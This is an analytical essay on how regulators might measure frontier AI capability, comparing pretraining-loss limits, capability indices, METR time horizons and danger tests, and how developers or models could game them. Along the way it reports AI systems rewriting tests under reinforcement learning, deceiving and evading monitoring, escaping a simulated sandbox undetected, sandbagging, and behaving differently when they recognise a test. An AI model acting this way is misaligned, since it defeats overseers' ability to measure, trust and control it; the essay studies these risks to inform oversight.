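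But if loss measures potential, as this reply holds, a regulator has to know how much ability later training can draw out of a model at a given loss. GPT-4o and o3 were released less than a year apart and differ by 22 points. A regulator that had approved a loss of 0.90 as safe after testing GPT-4o would have approved o3 as well.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in a commentary on OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning, the shift Caputo had warned lawmakers about.

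### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan also argues that a developer could evade a loss limit with almost no effort. According to the summary of his argument in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer might, for example, change how it trains a model so that the loss is higher but the model is no weaker. This is a prediction based on Goodhart's law, and the summary mentions no case of anyone having done it.

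A developer could add a step that takes 7 per cent off every probability the model assigns and spreads the total evenly over its vocabulary. The loss on a typical token would rise by −ln 0.93, or about 0.07, so a model at 0.68 would measure about 0.75. The model would still rank the possible next tokens in the same order, and the developer could remove the step after the measurement.

An inspector with access to the model could defeat this trick by readjusting the probabilities to fit a separate sample of text before measuring. Other methods would be harder to undo. For example, if the official test used code in a certain style, a developer could leave that style out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. The boundary between pretraining and later training is also unclear, as Pachocki acknowledges. A company could stop pretraining at 0.71, record the result, and then continue the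 same kind of training under another name. A rule would have to specify when to measure and what training may follow.

Pachocki writes that pretraining loss has held up over time as a measure, because many research teams have worked hard to improve it and doing so has kept producing gains in general intelligence. But those teams all wanted the loss to be low. A legal limit would give developers their first reason to want it high, so its record so far is weak evidence of how reliable it would be under such a limit.

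### Pushing work into reinforcement learning

If a law capped only pretraining, companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous because it carries a greater risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended.

Engineers call each reinforcement learning task, together with its scoring, an environment. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it. For example, a coding task that rewards the model whenever the tests pass may teach it to rewrite the tests. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

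Other research supports the mechanism. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects Kaplan's worry with a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. Models in that study learned to cheat on programming tasks, then began to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations their training had not covered. Gray Swan, a security company that measures how often AI agents cheat, also says that models often learn to cheat in training.

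This does not show that reinforcement learning is generally riskier than pretraining. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan results ranging from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to double figures for several competitors. Developers now use reinforcement learning routinely, so the spread suggests that the quality of the environments matters at least as much as their number. A cap on pretraining could still make things worse if companies rushed to build thousands of new environments and checked them less carefully.

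Kaplan gives some evidence about the other side of the comparison, too. In Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment, where a lower score is better, larger pretrained models do better:

- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

These figures only weakly support his view. They cover four models from one company, and all four went through both stages of training, so the effects of the two stages can't be separated. Kaplan himself cautions that models have become more aware of being tested. A larger model may score better partly because it recognises the test.

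### Comparing one company with another

A common limit on pretraining loss requires figures that are comparable across companies. One obstacle is that the average loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the second's cuts it into 200, their average losses are 0.8 and 1.0, and the second model appears farther from a limit of 0.7.

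Companies can easily solve this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens and expressing the result in bits. Both models in the example then have a loss of about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this solution when he backed OpenAI's initiative.

Differences in data are harder to remove. A model that has seen a lot of code in OpenAI's style will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally able model that hasn't. OpenAI does not trust its code test for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on other kinds of text. A shared test would need a broad mixture of text that no developer had trained on. If the text were public, it would soon end up in training data, and losses would fall without any gain in ability.

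With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has made one direct comparison. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to the test data, and Suleyman calls this a special case. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses over time, but on a separate chart from OpenAI's.

Pachocki's figures may not be fully comparable even between OpenAI's own models. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, an uncorrected chart would understate the improvement. Kaplan's comparison would not be affected, because it starts with GPT-4o.

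### The acceleration in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

How soon a limit would matter depends heavily on the choice of rate. From a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in almost three years at the old rate and in about five months at the new one.

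OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power. It says the automation of research played a smaller part, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) objects that METR's analysis should have included a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI may have been catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described a model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

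If so, the long-run average is a better guide than either line. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell from about 0.91 to about 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would take about 18 months to get from 0.76 to 0.70. The next few models should show which explanation is closer, because if OpenAI has been catching up, its progress will slow once it has caught up.

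The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

### Warning of abilities that nobody tests for

Loss has an advantage over any benchmark because it can fall as a model gains abilities that nobody has thought to test. As models got better at prediction, GPT-2 became arguably the first to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. A regulator who saw a company's loss approach 0.70 would have a reason to look for new dangers, even if nobody could yet say what they were.

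The warning would be vague, because OpenAI matched abilities to losses only after the models existed. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which level. Mowshowitz also questions how much the loss contributed to the breakthroughs in mathematics. Almost everything about AI models improves over time, so two improvements can coincide without one causing the other. The model with a loss of 0.76 may also have had better reinforcement learning than its predecessors.

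Regulators who relied on loss would also have had no warning of reasoning models. Loss changed by 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, while OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and science. A sharp fall in loss is therefore a good reason to test a model more widely, but a model whose loss has held steady still needs as much testing as before.

Pretraining loss is more suitable as a trigger for testing than as a limit on development. Developers know the loss before reinforcement learning begins, which leaves time to prepare tests, and unlike compute, it reflects improvements in training methods. Companies near the threshold would also be less tempted to make their loss look worse, because they would risk some extra testing rather than a halt to development.

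### What the companies disagree about

Both men want developers to accept common measures, and both say that loss doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. Pachocki's limits would also use "other measurements", which could include the scores Kaplan wants. For example, a rule could apply to any model with a loss below 0.89 or an index score above 145. It would cover GPT-4.5 because of its loss and o3 because of its score, but not GPT-4o or o1.

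Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more deeply about what later training does. Pachocki thinks it mostly draws out abilities that pretraining created, while Kaplan thinks it teaches new ones. If Pachocki is right, a limit on pretraining loss caps what a model can eventually do, even if developers take years to reach that cap. If Kaplan is right, a company could stop improving its pretraining and still produce increasingly dangerous models.

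Pachocki and Kaplan also want to restrict different activities. Pachocki would have a company stop short of the next level of pretraining until monitoring catches up. According to IT之家, Kaplan proposes an index of abilities after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. Under this proposal, a company could train its next model but would have to wait before using it to develop a successor. Anthropic had proposed some similar measurements in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommends tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their computing power, but it does not include loss.

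A limit on pretraining is more urgent if monitoring can't keep up with stronger base models. Kaplan concedes that such models can do more of their reasoning without showing it in the chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains when asked to. Kaplan still expects that separate monitoring models, if strengthened in proportion to the base models, could help catch specific misconduct such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to work less well as pretraining improves.

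OpenAI and Anthropic could test part of this on models they already have. Either company could apply the same reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses, then apply increasing amounts of it to one base model, measuring ability and misconduct each time. If ability rose much more with lower loss than with more reinforcement learning, a limit on loss would restrain more than Kaplan expects. If misconduct rose mainly with more reinforcement learning, his warning about pushing companies towards it would have much better support than four misalignment scores provide.

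## Test scores as the measure

As an alternative to a limit on pretraining loss, Kaplan suggests testing models after all their training and acting on the scores. A test can identify a capable model however its developer trained it, including through distillation or reinforcement learning. But test scores have wide margins of error, and tests stop being useful within a few years. Regulators could use an index of general capability, the length of task a model can complete, or a test of one particular danger.

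### Capability indices

Averaging benchmark scores is a poor way to compare models, because a model tested only on easy benchmarks would come out ahead. Exam boards have the same problem when pupils sit different papers. They solve it with item response theory, a family of mathematical models that link an unobservable trait to the answers people give (Columbia Public Health, *Item Response Theory*). Epoch AI uses this approach to combine 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

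The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once.

For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, an ECI of 141.96. The model scored 78 per cent on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and 19 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath. If a is 0.15 for both tests, the formula gives a difficulty of about 133.5 for the mock AIME and about 151.6 for FrontierMath. A new model that is tested only on FrontierMath and scores 44 per cent would then have a capability of about 150 and a predicted score of 92 per cent on the mock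 AIME.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every C and every D would change none of the predictions, so a model with an ECI of 150 is not twice as capable as one with 75. Because the program fits all the C and D values together, adding a new benchmark can shift scores that Epoch AI has already published. A model at 149.5 could cross a legal threshold of 150 without any change to the model itself, unless the law specified a fixed version of the index.

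Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the company's own test results and includes models it has not released, so outsiders cannot recalculate it. The two indices mostly agree where they overlap, but a threshold of 148 would cover o3 under Anthropic's index but not under Epoch AI's.

Both indices are also based on the assumption that a model's abilities rise together. This is mostly true, which is why one number can predict so many results. But a model that was excellent at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else would get a middling score, even though safety rules exist partly to catch models like that.

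### Time horizons

METR measures capability in units that are easier to picture. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers define a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. They first timed people with relevant expertise on each task. They then ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the success rates:

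chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's time horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve as in the ECI, with task length in place of difficulty.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80 per cent success rate, its horizon was only 27 minutes. On a logistic curve, those two figures imply that halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, and that the horizon at 90 per cent success would be about 7 minutes. A law with a one-hour threshold would therefore have covered the model if it used the 50 per cent success rate, but not if it used 80 per cent.

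In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that pace, a public model would reach a threshold of 100 hours in about seven months.

### Measurement error at a legal line

Suppose a law applies to models with an index score of 150 or more, and a model's true capability is 152. If the standard error (the typical size of a measurement error) is 3 points, the model will score below 150 about one time in four, and a model whose true capability is 148 will score above 150 equally often.

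The chance of escaping regulation then depends heavily on the rules for repeat testing. If the developer may run three independent tests and submit the lowest result, the model at 152 has a 58 per cent chance of escaping regulation. If the regulator averages four independent tests, the chance falls to 9 per cent. But averaging reduces only the errors that vary from one test to the next. It does not correct the scores if the benchmarks suit one company's models badly and every run is too low.

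A legislature could also set the line lower to allow for error. If models become dangerous at 150 and the law applies at 145, a model at 150 would avoid regulation only about one time in twenty. But a model at 145 would have an even chance of being regulated. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, the lower line would bring models under the law about four months earlier.

Errors in time horizons are much larger. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of about 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Two equally capable models could score at opposite ends of that range, and a law with a 24-hour threshold would cover only one of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an even wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, a measurement METR considered extremely noisy.

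The intervals are wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge these models. When a model completes almost every task, a few long ones determine where the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent, and one more success or failure can move the estimate by hours. More long tasks would help, but an expert has to spend days completing each one so that METR knows how long it takes.

### Tests that wear out

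Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. The ECI formula shows why. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.15, a model whose capability rises from 145 to 155 improves its score from 50 to 82 per cent. The same 10-point gain from 175 to 185 raises the score only from 98.9 to 99.8 per cent, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. Benchmarks with steeper curves saturate faster, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most questions to answering most of them.

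A benchmark named in a law could be useless before anyone replaced it, even if an agency reviewed it every two years, as under the FRONTIER Act. An index lasts longer because its operator can add new tests and link them to the old ones through models tested on both. But a legislature that lets the operator do this gives it part of the power to decide which models the law covers.

If a model fails most of a hard test of weapons knowledge, its developer has some evidence that it lacks the ability, but a near-perfect score shows only that the model is at least as good as the test can measure. The developer must then find harder tests, rely on weaker evidence, or treat the model as dangerous.

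### Elicitation and computation at run time

A model's test score depends on the tools it has and how much reasoning it does, so Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting as a separate entry. Instructions and repeated attempts can also affect the score. Testers try to bring out the best a model can do, which is called elicitation, and two honest teams may differ in how well they do it.

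Suppose a model solves 38 per cent of a set of hacking tasks when testers spend $1 on computation for each task, 52 per cent at $10 and 66 per cent at $100. If a law covers models that score at least 60 per cent, this model is exempt when tested at $10, even though any customer who spends $100 per task can get the higher performance. The developer may have chosen $10 because it is the usual budget for such tests, or it may have gamed the threshold by choosing a budget that kept the score below 60 per cent.

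The gap can be especially large inside AI companies. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that they run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary users do. A rule meant to cover what a company can do with its own model would have to require testing with as much computation as the company uses.

Regulators could set a minimum budget in law, or require results at several budgets to see whether performance is still rising. They would also need to know how the testing went. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered what METR called an assurance checklist for METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. Cheating can raise a model's score above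 its true ability, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can mark, because paying experts to judge thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's original tasks were all of this kind and that none involved working or competing with other agents. Few penalised mistakes or required using a limited resource carefully. METR itself listed these differences from real work, but Witkin thinks they are serious enough that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He also criticises METR for using times from a small, unrepresentative group of people.

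Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The tasks models completed there were much shorter. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task length inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The comparison is inexact because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may describe them poorly, but it is good evidence that a model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily do half of all 27-hour jobs.

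For a legal threshold, this bias would matter less if it were constant. If real-world horizons were always a tenth of METR's, a legislature worried about ten-hour jobs could set the threshold at 100 hours. But Naam's figures suggest that the gap is growing, so by next year a threshold that is right this year would cover weaker models than intended.

More broadly, developers of AI tests have rarely checked what their tests measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* notes that designers often build benchmarks without formal notions of validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to) or reliability (whether it gives consistent results). A model's average score reveals little about how it would do on different work. School exams have these problems too, but examiners have studied them for decades.

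### Danger tests in company frameworks

Danger tests avoid some of this by directly measuring abilities that could do harm. The biology tests cover laboratory skill and help to novices. To test cyber ability, developers put a model in an isolated computer network and see how far it can break in. In tests of AI research, the model might have to make a training program run faster, and testers compare its result with those of human experts.

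The choice of what to score can greatly change the result. Suppose a simulated cyberattack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each independently 90 per cent of the time. It would complete the whole attack about 35 per cent of the time. A new version that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time would complete about 60 per cent of attacks. The gain is 5 percentage points if the threshold is based on the average success rate per step, but about 25 if it is based on complete attacks.

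Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, test results inform the company's judgement of risk. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating for the risk from automated AI research at "low" in that month's risk report, but was noticeably less confident in the rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

The same report shows why a capability score alone cannot measure risk. Anthropic gave a worse rating to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that filter dangerous requests, though the model's ability had not changed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also finds it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of the main dangers it assessed. Anthropic reasoned that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but a regulator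 writing the list after the break-in at Hugging Face might well have included them.

A company can also change what happens when a model crosses one of its thresholds. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with safety goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a reasonable argument for a binding rule that covers everyone, but it also shows that a voluntary threshold can guarantee little.

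Anthropic's research tests were saturated, so the company had to rely more on other evidence, including surveys of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was small and its questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when they had taken 19 per cent longer. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the evidence was not public.

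### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The rate threshold in Anthropic's policy applies when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic was approaching that rate. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

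METR fitted one growth rate to Anthropic's AECI scores before October 2025 and another to later scores. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It roughly estimated that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

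The result depends on which models the calculation includes and how it treats them.

| Estimate | Basis | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Company's judgement | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, September | Company's estimate | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | AECI without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR, November | AECI with those models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
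| METR, November | Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Toby Ord | AECI, allowing for one large training run | 1.4 |

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three of them between July and October. A law that counted only released models would have understated the acceleration, and a company could keep its measured rate down by using its best models internally and delaying their release.

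Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 this year. If the larger run contributed 5 points that won't recur, the underlying gain is 14, or 1.4 times the old rate. METR's finding about compute doesn't fully rebut his argument, because a company can put a larger share of a steadily growing budget into one run.

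Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that Anthropic had redacted METR's main reasons for its conclusion and left only the scores. METR did say the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks and models, and almost every version gave a figure near 2. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to cast doubt on the result using public data and ended up convinced.

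METR listed its own reasons to doubt the estimate in a summary that uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, which would fit a company that had been catching up. The estimate could be too low because the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Mathematics scores, for example, have not accelerated much even while AI has been solving famous open problems.

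Staff gave far higher estimates in informal polls on the company's messaging system. Users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as normal, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and the company would not progress 12 times as fast if programmers wrote code 12 times as fast but still waited just as long for experiments.

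### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic wrote in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and concluded that it had not reached the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so Anthropic's wording was literally correct, but METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The uncertainty runs from about 1.5 to 2.8, so the true factor could have been 2 or higher.

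The definition also leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic's stock-market filing describes the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the rate attributable to AI is 1.72 times the old one, which would be below the threshold. But METR's range for the overall rate extends to 3, and at 2.5 the same calculation gives 2.2, which would be above it. Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold is plausible, but the published figures do not settle the question.

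Anthropic's position changed during November. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The warning was based on its expectations for future models, not current ones, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had not designated any current model as over the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

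METR published its assessment three days later. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, although it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup would hurt the company commercially and help other developers accelerate too. He promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement.

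His second reason has some force, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would increase the risk METR was studying. But it does not explain why a government should not see the evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, and a statute with a rate threshold could give an agency confidential access from the start.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic now accepts in a more recent filing that it has crossed its threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic has said only that it is evaluating the implications, and has not announced what it will do.

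Even with full access, a regulator would learn of an acceleration late. Suppose a company's true rate of progress doubles from 10 to 20 points a year, and the regulator compares one score at the start with one at the end, each with a standard error of 3. It would take more than eight months for the extra gain to exceed what chance would produce one time in twenty. By then, the company would have made as much progress as it would have made in about 17 months at the old rate. More frequent measurements would shorten the delay, but the real acceleration, which METR dates to October 2025, was also recognised slowly. After Mythos was announced the following spring, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, still thought it was too early to tell. Anthropic told investors that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again.

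## Scoring low on purpose

Anthropic wrote its own acceleration threshold and decides what happens when it crosses that threshold. If a law attached costly duties to a test score, every developer near the threshold would have a reason to prefer a low score. At present, developers mostly want high scores because high scores help them sell models. A company close to a legal threshold may want a high score for its customers and a low one for the regulator.

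### Inflated scores on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented distortion of AI scores inflates them. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that an undisclosed policy let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

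In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions of a model added about 100 points to its rating. On this kind of scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests, so selection alone can make one of two equal models look clearly better. The researchers also raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

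Developers can use the same method to get a low score. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model with the same true capability, and each test score has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high and the lowest about 4.6 points too low. The developer could advertise the highest score and report the lowest without falsifying either. The gap of about 9 points equals nearly eight months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

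Customers and regulators often look at different tests, which makes it easier for a company to claim high ability to one and low ability to the other. Hacking is an exception, because companies sell that ability to people who defend software. Anthropic advertises that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software flaws, so it would struggle to convince a regulator that the model is poor at finding them. Nobody advertises help with biological weapons, so a regulator has no sales claims to compare with a low score on that ability.

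### How a developer can lower a score

The table sorts the ways of lowering a score by who acts and what changes. "Opportunity" means only that little would stop someone from using the method. "Ability" means that someone has shown the method works, and "intent" means there is evidence that someone used it to get a particular score.

| Who acts | What changes | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
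| Developer | Effort put into the test | Opportunity |
| Developer | Version tested, or the date of the test | Opportunity, and one unproven suspicion of intent |
| Developer | Safeguards left on during the test | Opportunity |
| Developer | Which results it reports | Ability and intent, but to raise scores |
| Developer | The model, trained to underperform when tested | Ability, in experiments |
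| Model | Its own effort (sandbagging) | Ability, when someone instructs it or gives it a reason |
| Model | Its behaviour once it suspects a test | Ability, but the effect on capability scores is unknown |

Weak effort is the hardest to prove, because a company may keep its testing budget small just to save money. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says that stronger elicitation usually takes more resources, which makes informative tests slower and much more expensive. Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, some of the headline results depended on Anthropic's internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. A company can lower its score by leaving such settings out.

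A developer could also submit a restricted version of its model for testing. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable passes high-risk cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. A hacking test run on Fable would therefore partly measure Opus 4.8. The result would be fair under a rule about what the public can do with Fable, but badly misleading under one about what a thief could do with the stolen parameters.

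The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, switches such safeguards off. A model may still refuse, and how refusals are counted can change the result a great deal. AISI asked Mythos 5.2 to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. According to 凤凰网, the model refused in 64 per cent of its runs and escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs where it tried. Counting refusals as failures would have lowered the success rate to roughly 16 per cent. AISI left them out, which is right for a measure of ability, since a user may find a way round a refusal.

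Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened parts of Mythos 5.2 before release to stay below a threshold in its own policy. This is the only case in which anyone suspects intent. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* says that METR had tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research. Anthropic then estimated its rate of progress at 1.88 times the old rate, just under the policy's threshold of 2, although 32 of 100 repeat calculations gave 2 or more.

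He has no direct evidence for this, and there are innocent explanations, since late safety training can reduce a model's abilities. Giving METR the stronger version would also be an odd way to hide it, and Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release that it had met the threshold anyway. But a law that required tests only of released models would give a company a reason to weaken a model before release, because it could keep the stronger version for its own research.

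Developers can also choose their testers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, though AISI did test Mythos 5.2. Developers can choose what to put in a legal filing, too. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate one. He doubts that a legislature could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

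### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen put engine software in 11 million vehicles to cheat on emissions tests. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The software monitored the steering wheel, which hardly moves in such a test, along with the car's speed, running time and air pressure. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls properly. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of pollutants, according to *AI Deception* (2023).

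Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted many times the limit for nitrogen oxides. A BMW mostly stayed within it, which showed that a car could meet the limit in real driving. Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts how an employee defied instructions in August 2015 and told regulators about the software.

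Regulators then made the tests harder to recognise. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add unpredictable driving patterns to its checks. From September 2017, new types of car in the European Union also had to pass a test on public roads. This test was harder to cheat but less precise, because road conditions vary, so the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

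*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies the legal term for Volkswagen's software to AI models that behave differently in tests and in use. It argues that training pressure has already produced such behaviour in leading models without anyone designing it. The term still fits in that case, because American emissions rules define a defeat device by what it does in normal driving, not by the engineer's motive.

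The evidence would be harder to find, though. Volkswagen's engineers had written a switch into the software, and investigators could look for it. In a language model, any such switch would be spread across billions of parameters that nobody can yet read reliably. *Certified Safe* predicts that this lack of understanding will give AI developers new ways to defeat a regulator.

### Models that underperform

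A model can come to underperform in tests without understanding anything about regulation. *AI Deception* describes a 2020 experiment with self-replicating simulated agents. The experimenter ran a safety test to remove the ones that multiplied too fast. Agents that happened to slow down during the test survived, and the population came to consist mostly of fast replicators that slowed down when tested.

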